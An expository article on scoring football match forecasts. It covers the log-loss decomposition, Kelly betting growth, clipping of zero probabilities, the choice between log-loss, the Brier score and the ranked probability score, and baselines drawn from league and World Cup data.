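Two forecasters can reach the same log-loss with different faults, one by failing to tell matches apart and the other by exaggerating. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that any proper score separates into parts that measure these things. For log-loss, group together the matches that received the same forecast. Let w be a group's share of all matches, o its observed frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins, p its forecast, and ō the frequencies over all matches. Then

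log-loss = H(ō) − Σ w D(o‖ō) + Σ w D(o‖p).

The first term is the uncertainty of the results, measured by the entropy of their overall frequencies, which no forecaster can change. It equals the log-loss of a forecaster who submits those frequencies for every match. The second is the forecaster's gain from telling matches apart, which increases as the groups' frequencies differ more from the overall ones. The third is the penalty for poor calibration.

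Suppose a forecaster uses only two forecasts, each for 100 matches. The first gives a home win 75%, a draw 15% and an away win 10%, and those matches end in 60 home wins, 24 draws and 16 away wins. The second gives 15%, 20% and 65%, and those matches end in 26 home wins, 28 draws and 46 away wins. The outcome rated most likely happens in 106 of the 200 matches, or 53%, but the forecaster gave it an average probability of 70%.

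The forecaster can soften the forecasts by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This never changes which of the three is largest, so the picks stay the same.

| | First 100 matches | Second 100 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 75 / 15 / 10 | 15 / 20 / 65 |
| Softened forecast | 55.2 / 24.7 / 20.1 | 23.6 / 27.3 / 49.1 |
| Actual frequencies | 60 / 24 / 16 | 26 / 28 / 46 |

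| | Original | Softened |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the results | 1.076 | 1.076 |
| Gain from telling matches apart | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Loss from poor calibration | +0.066 | +0.005 |
| Log-loss | 1.069 | 1.008 |

The original forecasts improved on the log-loss of the overall frequencies by only 0.007, because exaggerated probabilities lost nine tenths of the improvement the forecaster's knowledge could have given. Softening the forecasts recovers nearly all of that loss and leaves accuracy at 53%. In practice, a forecaster would choose the power on earlier matches and then apply it to new ones, because choosing it on the matches being scored would make the forecasts look better than they are.

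Real forecasts have to be grouped into bins, as in any calibration check, so the terms depend on bin width, and in small bins chance variation looks like poor calibration. For yes-or-no events, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* avoids hand-chosen bins by comparing the forecasts with a recalibrated version of themselves. Its split is exact and, unlike those of earlier methods, never produces negative parts.

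The gain from telling matches apart measures what this forecaster achieved, not what was possible. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) adds a term for information that the forecaster had but failed to use. Suppose the home side's best striker was injured in 50 of the 100 matches forecast at 75/15/10, and the forecaster knew it. Giving all 100 the same forecast loses information that recalibration can't restore. A further term covers information that would have helped but wasn't in the data.

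### What a lead is worth to a bettor

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagines a gambler who receives tips over a noisy telegraph wire. Betting the whole bankroll on the likelier side each time maximises expected wealth but eventually leads to ruin. Kelly's gambler instead maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll, because each bet multiplies the bankroll and so adds to its logarithm. By the law of large numbers, the average of those additions converges to its expected value.

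Suppose a bettor stakes the whole bank on every match, dividing it among the three outcomes in proportion to the forecast. If outcome k happens, the other two stakes are lost and the bank becomes p(k) times the decimal odds on k. When the market forecast r comes from the proportional method and the bookmaker's margin is m, the odds are 1/((1 + m) × r(k)). The logarithm of the bank therefore changes by ln p(k) − ln r(k) − ln(1 + m), and averaging over many matches gives

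growth per match = market's log-loss − forecaster's log-loss − ln(1 + m).

A bettor stakes the whole bank on each match, split across win, draw and loss in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Without a margin, a log-loss 0.005 lower than the bookmaker's would multiply the bank by 6.7 over 380 successive matches. A 5% margin reduces the log of the bank by ln 1.05 = 0.049 a match, about ten times the gain from the better forecasts, and the same bettor would turn £1 million into about 6p.

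Kelly proves that when the bookmaker takes no margin, the bank grows fastest if the bettor divides it among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. The bettor doesn't need to hold any money back, because stakes in proportion to the inverse odds return exactly the total staked for every result. With a margin, those stakes lose money, and the best plan usually leaves part of the bank unstaked.

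Take the earlier odds of 1.60, 4.00 and 5.50, with their margin of 5.7%, and a bettor whose forecast of 65/20/15 is exactly right. The forecast's expected lead in log-loss over the market forecast is 0.007, but the margin takes away 0.055, so spreading the whole bank across the three results in proportion to the forecast shrinks it by about 4.7% a match. Kelly's rule is to stake 6.7% of the bank on the home win and keep the rest, which makes the bank grow by about 0.13% a match. A bettor who stakes selectively can therefore profit from a lead far smaller than the margin, but the growth is no longer the lead minus a fixed amount, and it can't be calculated from log-loss alone.

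Kelly's rule is also sensitive to small forecasting errors. The home bet breaks even at a 62.5% chance, so a forecaster who says 65% when the truth is 62% would bet and lose money on average. MacKay notes that many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of what the rule recommends, because overestimating the edge is so costly. The rule also assumes that winnings can be staked again. A gambler who can bet only one dollar a week and can't reinvest winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

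### A probability of zero

A forecaster who gives the actual result a probability of zero has an infinite log-loss, however well they forecast the other matches. This is the main objection to the measure. Selten complained that the rule treats calling something impossible, when it is merely very improbable, as "an unforgivable sin". Shuford and colleagues, who proved that it is the only local proper score, thought the infinite penalty made it impossible to use on students, because a teacher cannot give a mark of minus infinity. According to a story on the blog Decision Science News, however, Ron Howard, a decision scientist at Stanford, had students give probabilities to the answers in a multiple-choice exam and scored them by the logarithm.

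Log-loss is infinite when a forecast gives the actual result a probability of zero, which is defensible because zero is an extreme claim. Someone who meant it would accept a bet against the outcome at any odds, and the infinite loss corresponds to the bankruptcy that could follow. McCutcheon points out that giving the result even one chance in a trillion limits the loss to about 40 bits, or 27.6 in natural units. MacKay recommends Cromwell's rule, which says that a forecaster should never state a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

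Selten's other complaint is that log-loss depends too much on differences between tiny probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, which nobody can estimate. McCutcheon answers that such outcomes are so rare that they hardly change the average. That argument is convincing for a coin landing on its edge, but less so for football, where outsiders do win. If an away side has a 2% chance and the forecaster says 0.1%, the expected log-loss is 0.041 higher per match than it would be with the correct probability. The penalty is deserved, because the forecast implies odds of 1,000 when the fair odds are 50, but a few such matches can decide a close comparison.

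Scorers usually clip the forecasts by raising any probability below a small threshold to that threshold and reducing the others in proportion so that the three still sum to 1. Every probability below the threshold then gets the same score, so the clipped score isn't strictly proper there.

The threshold to which zero probabilities are raised before taking the logarithm can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose forecaster A has a log-loss of 0.960 over 99 matches and gave the result of the hundredth a probability of zero, while forecaster B averages 1.000 over all 100. Using natural logarithms, A's average over all 100 matches is 0.996 with a threshold of 0.01 and 1.019 with a threshold of 0.001. Since lower log-loss is better, A ranks ahead of B with the first threshold and behind with the second.

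| Threshold | A's log-loss | B's log-loss | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.996 | 1.000 | A |
| 0.1% | 1.019 | 1.000 | B |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.296 | 1.000 | B |
| None | infinite | 1.000 | B |

The ranking reverses at a threshold of about 0.7%. At 10⁻¹⁵, long the default in the Python library scikit-learn, forecaster A looks much worse than someone who always gives each outcome one third, entirely because of one match. The data can't determine the right threshold, so organisers should announce it before the first match, and anyone reporting a comparison should state it along with the number of results it affected. If the order of two methods depends on the threshold, the report should give both orders. The simplest solution is to require submitted forecasts to give every outcome at least 1%, so that no scorer has to alter them afterwards.

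## Choosing between log-loss, the Brier score and the ranked probability score

The main alternatives to log-loss in football are the Brier score and the ranked probability score (RPS), both of which come from weather forecasting. Brier published his score in 1950, and Epstein proposed the RPS in 1969. *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS*, a conference talk, describes how the RPS became a major tool as weather centres began to issue probabilities for almost everything they predict. Football researchers began using it after 2012, and Wheatcroft, its main critic, thinks it has become perhaps the most widely used score for football forecasts. All three scores usually rank a good forecaster above a bad one, but they can rank two good forecasters differently.

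### How the Brier score and the RPS work

Call the forecast probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win h, d and a. Let H, D and A be 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the other two. Then

Brier = (h − H)² + (d − D)² + (a − A)²

RPS = ½ × [(h − H)² + (h + d − H − D)²].

The RPS compares running totals in the order home, draw, away. The term (h − H)² measures the error in the chance that the home side wins, and (h + d − H − D)² the error in the chance that it avoids defeat. Since the probabilities sum to 1, an error in the chance of avoiding defeat is the same size as the error in the chance of an away win, so

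RPS = ½ × [(h − H)² + (a − A)²].

In football, the RPS is half the sum of the Brier score's win and loss terms, with the draw term left out. If only two results are possible, it becomes the squared error for a yes-or-no event, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) relies on this for a video game without draws, where there is no need to choose between the two scores.

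A forecast of 55% for a home win, 25% for a draw and 20% for an away win gets these scores:

| Result | Log-loss | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.598 | 0.305 | 0.121 |
| Draw | 1.386 | 0.905 | 0.171 |
| Away win | 1.609 | 1.005 | 0.471 |

Log-loss and the Brier score penalise this forecaster nearly as much for a draw as for an away win. The RPS penalises a draw only a little more than a home win. Statisticians call this property of the RPS sensitivity to distance.

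All three scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no event with true probability q, a forecast of p has an average squared error of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast doesn't affect the second term, so the average error is lowest only when p equals q. The Brier score adds these errors for the home win, draw and away win. The RPS averages them for the home win and away win, whose probabilities determine the probability of a draw.

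The scores differ in how heavily they penalise different mistakes. The table gives the average penalty, in thousandths, for stating wrong probabilities instead of the true ones.

| True probabilities | Forecast | Log-loss | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 27 / 28 | 50 / 27 / 23 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 45 / 27 / 28 | 50 / 22 / 28 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 80 / 18 / 2 | 81.9 / 18 / 0.1 | 41 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

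The RPS penalty for moving five points from the away win to the home win is twice the penalty for moving them from the draw, while log-loss and the Brier score penalise the two errors almost equally. In the last row, the forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to an outsider whose true chance is 2%. This is by far the worst error in the table under log-loss, but the mildest under the Brier score and RPS.

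### The case for rewarding near misses

Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that the results of a football match have an order. They compared them to temperatures, where a forecast of 9 degrees is much closer to an outcome of 10 than a forecast of 49 is, rather than to lottery numbers, where all wrong guesses are equally wrong. When the home team leads by one goal, the away team needs one goal to draw and two to win, so they argued that after a home win a score should penalise probability placed on an away win more than probability placed on a draw. They found nine earlier studies that had evaluated football models with an explicit scoring rule. None had used the ranked probability score, and they called all the rules in those studies inadequate.

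Their evidence is five invented matches, each with a result and two forecasts, A and B, of which they consider A clearly better. The table uses the numbers that Wheatcroft reproduces. An open manuscript of the 2012 paper has different numbers for match 4 (60/30/10 against 60/10/30) and match 5 (50/45/5 against 55/10/35), but all three scores rank the forecasts the same way in both versions. Each cell gives A's score and then B's.

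| Match | Result | Forecast A | Forecast B | Log-loss | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home win | 100 / 0 / 0 | 90 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 0.105 | 0 / 0.020 | 0 / 0.0050 |
| 2 | Home win | 80 / 10 / 10 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.223 / 0.693 | 0.060 / 0.375 | 0.0250 / 0.1563 |
| 3 | Draw | 35 / 30 / 35 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.204 / 1.204 | 0.735 / 0.860 | 0.1225 / 0.1850 |
| 4 | Home win | 60 / 25 / 15 | 60 / 15 / 25 | 0.511 / 0.511 | 0.245 / 0.245 | 0.0913 / 0.1113 |
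| 5 | Home win | 57 / 33 / 10 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.562 / 0.511 | 0.304 / 0.240 | 0.0975 / 0.1000 |

In matches 1 and 2, a score only has to reward a higher probability on the actual result. In match 3, both forecasts gave the draw 30%, and the authors prefer A because its even split between the two sides is "more indicative of a draw". The Brier score also ranks A first there, so only matches 4 and 5 require a score to account for the order of the results.

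In match 4 both forecasts gave the home win 60%, and A put more of the remaining 40% on the draw than B did. The authors call match 5 the most controversial, because they prefer A even though B gave the actual result a higher probability. They defend this with the example of a gambler who wants to bet that the home side won't lose. A gave the away side a 10% chance and B gave it 20%, so A would have been the better guide to that bet.

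Only the RPS ranks A first in all five matches. Constantinou and Fenton don't claim that it is the only valid score, and warn that a forecaster who beats a bookmaker on it won't necessarily make money. Others had made the general argument before them, including Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), whose *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* constructed families of strictly proper scores that take the order of events into account.

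### What one result can show

Wheatcroft replied in 2021 that the result of one match can't show which of two forecasts is better, because that depends on the true probabilities. In match 1, forecast A gave the home win 100% and the home side won. But if the true chances were 90% for a home win and 10% for a draw, B was exactly right and A was wrong to rule out a draw, which would eventually happen over a run of such matches.

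Applying the same test to match 5 means working out which forecast has the better average score for a given set of true probabilities. If the home side's true chance of winning is 60%, all three scores favour A when the away side's true chance is small and B when it is large. The changeover comes at 14.0% for the Brier score, 14.2% for log-loss and 14.6% for the RPS, so the disagreement over a single home win almost disappears on average.

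The scores disagree again when the home side is a strong favourite. If the true probabilities are 80%, 13% and 7%, A does better on average under the RPS, while B does better under log-loss and the Brier score. Wheatcroft considers the extreme case where a home win is certain. A still has the better RPS, even though it gave the home win a lower probability, because it put more of the remaining probability on the draw than B did. He calls this counterintuitive and a possible weakness of the RPS.

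He also finds the idea of a forecast "indicative of a home win" arbitrary. Moving three points from the draw to the away win in A, to make it 57/30/13, is enough to give B the better RPS. A gambler who wants to bet against the away side should score forecasts of an away win directly, as a yes-or-no question, because a forecaster may be poor at separating home wins from draws and still good at judging the away side's chances.

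Another problem with the argument from goals is that the RPS uses only the result, so it treats a 1–0 win, which was one goal from a draw, the same as a 5–0 win, which was five goals from one. Someone who cares how close a match came to ending differently would do better to forecast and score the goal difference.

### Wheatcroft's two simulations

Wheatcroft reasoned that if sensitivity to distance adds useful information, the RPS should distinguish a perfect forecaster from an imperfect one in fewer matches, and he tested this twice.

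The first simulation reused the five pairs of forecasts. For each match in a run, the computer chose A or B at random as the true probabilities and drew a result from them. The perfect forecaster always stated the true probabilities, and the imperfect one stated the other set. Wheatcroft then counted how often each score gave the perfect forecaster the better average over runs of different lengths. Log-loss did best in match 5 at almost every length, while the other two scores performed similarly. It also did best in match 1 in long runs, in match 2 by a small margin, and generally in match 3 in runs of more than three matches. In match 4, log-loss and the Brier score did about equally well, and both clearly beat the RPS.

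The RPS loses information in match 4. Both forecasts give the home win 60%, so a home win is no evidence about which is right, and log-loss and the Brier score then score them equally. The RPS favours the forecast with the lower away-win probability by 0.02, even when that forecast is the wrong one. Since 60% of the matches end in home wins, this adds a lot of noise. By a rough calculation, the RPS needs about 1.6 times as many matches as log-loss for the same chance of picking the true forecast.

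The second simulation was closer to real football. Wheatcroft converted the odds on 39,343 matches in the top five English divisions into probabilities. For each simulated match, he drew one of these forecasts at random, treated its probabilities as the true ones, and drew a result from them. The imperfect forecaster submitted a different forecast from the same collection, with an average gap of less than a set limit between its three probabilities and the true ones. Wheatcroft tried limits of 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percentage points.

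With the two smallest limits, log-loss found the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS, with clear differences that were largest in long runs. With limits of 5 and 10 points, the three were hard to separate by eye. There was generally no significant difference between the Brier score and the RPS, but log-loss still tended to do significantly better than both. The cases with small errors matter most in practice, because competent forecasters rarely disagree by much.

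### When no forecaster is right

One forecaster in every simulation knew the true probabilities, which favours log-loss for a reason not specific to football. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, trace this advantage to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistical testing. When one of two fully specified sets of probabilities generated the data, the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the results. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two total log-losses. Wheatcroft's finding that log-loss did better than the RPS is therefore close to what theory predicts.

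The theorem is still of some practical use, because small departures from the truth reduce the test's power only a little. If one of two forecasts is nearly right, as a market's may be, log-loss should still work well. With larger errors, its advantage isn't guaranteed. Lerch and colleagues ran an experiment with two forecasts, neither of them true. One was a mixture of the true distribution and the other forecast, so it was the better of the two under any proper score. With 100 observations, a test using the continuous version of the RPS identified the better forecast more often than one using log-loss. That was a single set-up with measurements on a continuous scale, so it is weak evidence of how the RPS would do on football results.

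A more serious problem in practice is that there may be no single right answer to which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Suppose the true probabilities of a home win, draw and away win are 45%, 27% and 28%. One forecaster gives 50/27/23, which overrates the home side at the away side's expense. Another gives 51/21/28, which is right about the away side but underrates the draw.

| Forecast | Extra log-loss | Extra Brier score | Extra RPS |
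|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 27 / 23 | 0.0077 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| 51 / 21 / 28 | 0.0115 | 0.0072 | 0.0018 |

If these errors were typical of the two forecasters, the first would do better on log-loss and the Brier score and the second on the RPS. More matches wouldn't change this, because the scores penalise errors on the draw differently.

The economist Patton shows that rankings of forecasters generally depend on the choice of score when models are misspecified, when their parameters contain estimation error, or when forecasters each have information the others lack. Football forecasting methods tend to have all three problems. Wheatcroft accepts that choosing the best of several imperfect forecasters is subjective, and leaves the question of which kinds of error each score favours to future work.

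### Scoring what didn't happen

MacKay objects that the Brier score marks forecasters on the probabilities they gave to results that didn't happen. The same objection applies to the RPS, and Wheatcroft shares it. He argues that we learn little or nothing from a home win about how probable the draw was, so only the probability given to the actual result should count.

But Wheatcroft's own reply to Constantinou and Fenton applies to this complaint too. If one result can't show which forecast is better, it can't show that the Brier score was wrong to rate 50/30/20 above 55/45/0 in MacKay's Brazil example. The first forecast may have been right and the second reckless. The evidence that does count against the Brier score comes from simulations, in which it needs somewhat more matches than log-loss, a smaller disadvantage than the RPS has.

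The Brier score has two practical advantages over log-loss. It can't exceed 2 for any match, so one forecast of zero can't ruin a season and nobody has to choose a threshold for clipping. MacKay also explains its popularity by how easy it is to work with, since it splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability using nothing but squares. For the 200 matches split earlier, in which the forecaster used only 75/15/10 and 15/20/65, the Brier score is

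0.6514 − 0.0518 + 0.0444 = 0.6440.

The RPS splits into the same three parts as log-loss, in the same order: 0.2295 − 0.0257 + 0.0186 = 0.2224. Exaggeration cancelled 86% of the forecaster's gain under the Brier score, 72% under the RPS and 90% under log-loss, so the diagnosis is similar under all three.

The price of a bounded score is that it barely notices errors about outsiders, such as putting a 2% chance at 0.1%.

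### The argument since 2019

After winning the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, Hubácek, Sourek and Zelezný (2019) raised a different doubt about the RPS, the challenge's official score, in *Learning to Predict Soccer Results from Relational Data with Gradient Boosted Trees*. They reasoned that if the results form an ordered scale, the probabilities should rise or fall steadily from home win to away win. But their winning model made the draw the least probable result in about 30% of matches, and the bookmaker's odds did so in about 25%, mostly in matches without a clear favourite.

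That is true of football, but it is a weak objection to the RPS, which is strictly proper whatever the true probabilities are. The RPS does give some odd scores, though. If a forecaster gives two equal teams 38% each and the draw 24%, the RPS is 0.144 for a draw and 0.264 for a win by either side, so the forecaster scores best on the result they thought least likely. Every other sensible forecaster of that match also scores well from a draw, so this distorts comparisons on the same matches less than the raw figures suggest.

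Du (2021), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, agrees with Wheatcroft for more general reasons. He argues that log-loss can be read directly as probabilities or bits of information, while scores that also use the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen have no comparable meaning for someone making a decision. He recommends always including log-loss in an evaluation. For quantities such as temperature, the other scores he considers can also rank the same forecasts differently when the scale is transformed. Win, draw and loss have no such scale, so that point matters less in football.

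Researchers haven't settled which score to use. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024), a review, sets out both sides of the debate over sensitivity to distance and advises choosing the score to fit the purpose. Pitcan makes the RPS his primary score because the results are ordered, and also reports log-loss and the Brier score. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026), which updates its forecasts every minute of a match, cites Wheatcroft's criticism and reports both the RPS and log-loss. Shelopugin and Sirotkin use a form of log-loss as their main score and supplement it with the RPS and the Brier score.

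*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) constructs strictly proper scores for categories connected in any pattern, not just a simple order. Someone with a view about which football results are close to each other could in principle build a score around it, but their scores would be hard to compare with anyone else's.

### Matching the score to the purpose

Log-loss is the best default for deciding which of two methods gives better probabilities, provided each forecast gives every outcome at least a set minimum probability. It does best in the simulations, and one method's lead over the other can be read directly in bits or as faster growth of a bettor's bank.

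The Brier score suits a contest among amateurs who may give an outcome zero probability, or any other case where one very bad forecast shouldn't decide the ranking. Its simple arithmetic also makes it convenient for teaching people to calibrate their forecasts.

The RPS makes sense for comparing a new model with published ones that report nothing else, or when missing by one step is less serious than missing by two. A fan who only wants to know whether their team will avoid defeat can just score that one probability. Reporting all three scores has almost no downside, provided that the author has said beforehand which one will decide the comparison.

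Choosing the score after seeing the results gives a method three chances to come out ahead, and the three scores are most likely to disagree when methods perform similarly. Patton concludes that anyone commissioning forecasts should name the single score that will be used to judge them, since asking for honest probabilities isn't specific enough. Knowing the score also helps forecasters decide which errors to reduce in an imperfect model. Pitcan fixed his model's settings using six earlier seasons and scored the seven test seasons only once, which removed another opportunity to pick a flattering result.

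An announcement should give a score's formula as well as its name, because authors use the same name for different formulas. The log-loss that Shelopugin and Sirotkin report treats "home win or not", "draw or not" and "away win or not" as three separate yes-or-no forecasts and averages their log-losses. This version is still strictly proper, but a forecast of one third for each result scores 0.637 instead of the 1.099 it would score on the usual three-way log-loss. Unlike the usual version, it also depends on how the forecaster split the probability between the results that didn't happen. MacKay halves the Brier score and puts a minus sign in front.

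## Setting a baseline: what a forecaster who knows nothing about the teams scores

A log-loss of 0.99 can be good or poor depending on the matches, so researchers score other forecasts on the same matches for comparison. *Predictive Modeling of Lower-Level English Club Soccer Using Crowd-Sourced Player Valuations* (2024) uses three: a forecast of one third for each outcome, a model that knows only which side is at home, and the betting odds, which it treats as a "best possible model".

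### The bottom of the ladder

A forecast of one third for each outcome has a log-loss of ln 3 = 1.099 in every match, whatever the result. Picking one of the three outcomes at random is right 33.3% of the time, whatever the base rates are. MacKay contrasts the one-third forecaster with a dart-throwing chimp that gives a random outcome 100%. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, the one-third forecast scores 0.667 and the chimp averages 1.333. The chimp's log-loss becomes infinite the first time it is wrong.

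The next rung is the uninformed baseline, which submits the base rates for every match and therefore always picks the home win. Its log-loss over the 216,743 league matches collected by Dubitzky and colleagues takes three multiplications:

| Result | Share of matches | Minus the logarithm of the share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.4542 | 0.789 | 0.358 |
| Draw | 0.2711 | 1.305 | 0.354 |
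| Away win | 0.2747 | 1.292 | 0.355 |
| Sum | | | 1.067 |

The sum is the entropy of the base rates, because each share is both how often a result occurred and the probability the forecaster gave it. No other forecast repeated for every match scores better on these matches, so beating 1.067 requires giving different matches different probabilities.

The figure is similar for later matches. In the 206 matches of the 2017 challenge, which kicked off after the database closed, the same three probabilities would have had a log-loss of 1.068 and an accuracy of 45.1%. Knowing the base rates improves log-loss by only about 0.03 compared with giving each outcome a probability of one third.

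### Backing the side higher in the table

A slightly better-informed forecaster might back whichever side is higher in the league table. An invented league with equal numbers of four kinds of match shows roughly how well this works.

| Kind of match | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home side much stronger | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Home side slightly stronger | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Away side slightly stronger | 38% | 29% | 33% |
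| Away side much stronger | 20% | 24% | 56% |

Home sides win 43.5% of these matches, so always picking the home side is right 43.5% of the time. If the table always puts the stronger side higher, picking the higher side is right (67 + 49 + 33 + 56) / 4 = 51.25% of the time. The best possible picks are right 52.5% of the time. They differ from picking the higher side only when the away side is slightly stronger, because home advantage then makes the home side the favourite.

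Calculating a log-loss for this rule requires probabilities as well as picks. The forecaster could take them from the past results of higher-placed sides. In this league, the chances of a home win, draw and away win would be 58%, 23.5% and 18.5% when the higher side is at home, and 29%, 26.5% and 44.5% when it is away. This gives a log-loss of 1.020, compared with 1.073 for the base rates and 0.996 for the true probabilities. Knowing only which side is stronger therefore provides over two thirds of the possible improvement on the base rates.

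Real tables are less reliable, particularly early in a season. If the table is no better than a coin toss at ranking two slightly unequal sides, the rule's accuracy falls to about 49%.

### The top of the ladder

Pitcan reports a full set of real figures for the 2,660 Serie A matches in the seven seasons from 2019/20 to 2025/26. His base-rate forecaster uses only earlier matches. His two models rate each club's attack and defence, one using goals and the other shots on target, and both give more weight to recent matches.

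| Forecaster | Accuracy | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 33.3% with ties split | 1.099 |
| Base rates, 52 leagues, 2000–2017 | 45.4% | 1.067 |
| Base rates, Serie A, 2019/20–2025/26 | 40.6% | 1.085 |
| Shots model, same Serie A matches | 52.9% | 0.996 |
| Goals model, same Serie A matches | 53.4% | 0.986 |
| Market forecast, same Serie A matches | 54.8% | 0.962 |

In Serie A, forecasting the base rates lowers log-loss by only 0.014 compared with giving each outcome a probability of one third. The market's forecasts lower it by a further 0.123, so nearly all the improvement over equal thirds comes from knowing something about the teams.

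Only four of the nine outside teams that entered the 2017 challenge had a better RPS than a baseline that submitted each league's base rates. One of the five that did worse predicted 48.5% of results correctly, against 45.1% for the baseline, so it would have looked better on accuracy alone.

### Does an uninformed forecaster get half the results right?

Tossing a coin to choose between the home and away sides would have been right in only 36.4% of the matches in the 2000 to 2017 data, because more than a quarter of football matches are draws. People often say that a forecaster who knows nothing about the teams will get about half of the results right, but that is true of sports without draws.

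Always picking the home side does better, but its accuracy reached 50% in only three of the 52 leagues, Algeria's top division (54.4%) and Brazil's first and second divisions (50.8% and 50.2%). It was 49.9% in Greece and 42.7% in the fourth tier of English football. Home advantage has shrunk since then, so accuracy is now even further below 50% in most leagues. In the recent Serie A seasons, picking the home side was right only 40.6% of the time.

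Reaching 50% accuracy in an ordinary league generally requires some idea of which team is stronger, but not expert knowledge. The entrants in the 2017 challenge had only past scores, dates and team names, and the four with the best RPS were right between 51% and 54% of the time. So "about half" is a fair description of how often a simple method that uses past results is right. As a baseline for someone who knows nothing about the teams, it is about five percentage points too high on the older data and nine points too high in recent Serie A seasons.

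A baseline that is too high makes competent methods look useless. In Serie A, a forecaster who is right half the time achieves about two thirds of the betting market's improvement in accuracy over the base rates.

### What "55% correct" means

The market's favourite won 54.8% of Pitcan's 2,660 matches. In his 2018 study of ten earlier seasons, he quoted 55.3% for betting markets. A method that is right 55% of the time over several seasons of Serie A therefore picks results about as well as the bookmakers.

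Bookmakers' odds don't score that well everywhere. Goto and colleagues scored the odds of five bookmakers on 90,014 matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons and found log-losses between 1.003 and 1.006, depending on the bookmaker and on how they removed the margin. The gap from the 0.962 in Serie A is too large to be luck. A likely reason is the choice of leagues. Their data come from a website that, according to Wheatcroft, covers 22 European leagues, including five tiers of English football, and lower divisions tend to have fewer mismatches than a top division with a few rich clubs.

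Goto and colleagues don't report how often the favourites won. In the invented league above, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has a similar log-loss, 0.996, and the favourites win 52.5% of the time. Log-loss doesn't determine accuracy, but a little above 50% is a reasonable guess for the favourites' win rate in the 90,014 matches. If so, a method that is right 52% of the time could be as good as the market across many leagues but clearly worse in Serie A.

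### Why the baseline depends on the competition

The table below gives the entropy for individual leagues in the 2000 to 2017 data and for a World Cup on neutral ground. The World Cup figure uses MacKay's rates of 38% wins, 24% draws and 38% losses.

| Competition | Accuracy of the base-rate pick | Log-loss of the base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria, top division | 54.4% | 0.988 |
| New Zealand | 47.0% | 1.008 |
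| Brazil, top division | 50.8% | 1.033 |
| Morocco | 43.0% | 1.058 |
| Premier League | 46.5% | 1.061 |
| World Cup | 38.0% | 1.078 |
| Japan, second division | 39.6% | 1.088 |

Someone who knew only that a match was in the Algerian league would have had a log-loss of 0.988, better than the bookmakers achieved over the 90,014 European matches. This better score doesn't show skill, because home sides win so often in Algeria that results there are easier to forecast.

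Two leagues can also have similar baselines on accuracy but different ones on log-loss. Picking the home side was about as accurate in New Zealand as in the Premier League, but the log-loss of the base rates was 0.053 lower in New Zealand, mainly because draws were so rare there.

Scores also vary between seasons in the same league. The market's RPS in Serie A was 0.182 in 2020/21 and 0.197 in 2025/26. Pitcan's goals model scored 0.188 in 2020/21. Comparing that with the market's 2025/26 score would make the model look better, although the market beat it in all seven seasons.

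The World Cup has the lowest baseline accuracy in the table, but forecasters who can judge the teams' strength do far better there than in a league, because qualification brings together very unequal teams. At the 2026 tournament, the bookmaker's favourite won 64.4% of the matches. The closing odds had a Brier score of 0.498 according to *LLM-SoccerArena*, compared with 0.572 for the market in Serie A.

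The advantage of picking favourites depends on the stage of the tournament. Wang and colleagues report that the favourite won 64% of group matches and 81% of matches in the round of 32, when strong teams often met weak ones. From the quarter-finals onwards, favourites won only two of eight matches. That is too few matches to establish a rate, but one would expect closer matches among the last few teams.

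Favourites also did somewhat better than their odds implied. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that teams with an implied chance near 48% won 62% of the time, and those near 62% won 78% of the time. Heavy favourites, at about 81%, won about as often as expected. The favourites' 64.4% win rate therefore probably includes some luck, and favourites at a similar World Cup would probably win a little less often.

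### A method's share of the market's gain

One way to allow for easy and difficult competitions is to place each method on a scale where the base rates score 0% and the market scores 100%:

share = (base rates' log-loss − method's log-loss) / (base rates' log-loss − market's log-loss).

Pitcan's goals model improves on the base rates' log-loss by 1.0846 − 0.9858 = 0.0988, and the market improves on it by 1.0846 − 0.9620 = 0.1226. The model's share of the market's improvement is therefore 0.0988 / 0.1226 = 81%. The shots model's share is 72%. A negative share means a method is worse than the base rates, and a share above 100% means it beats the market.

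The goals model's share depends somewhat on the score used. It is 83% with the Brier score and 84% with the RPS. It is 90% with accuracy, because accuracy doesn't measure how much probability the model put on its picks.

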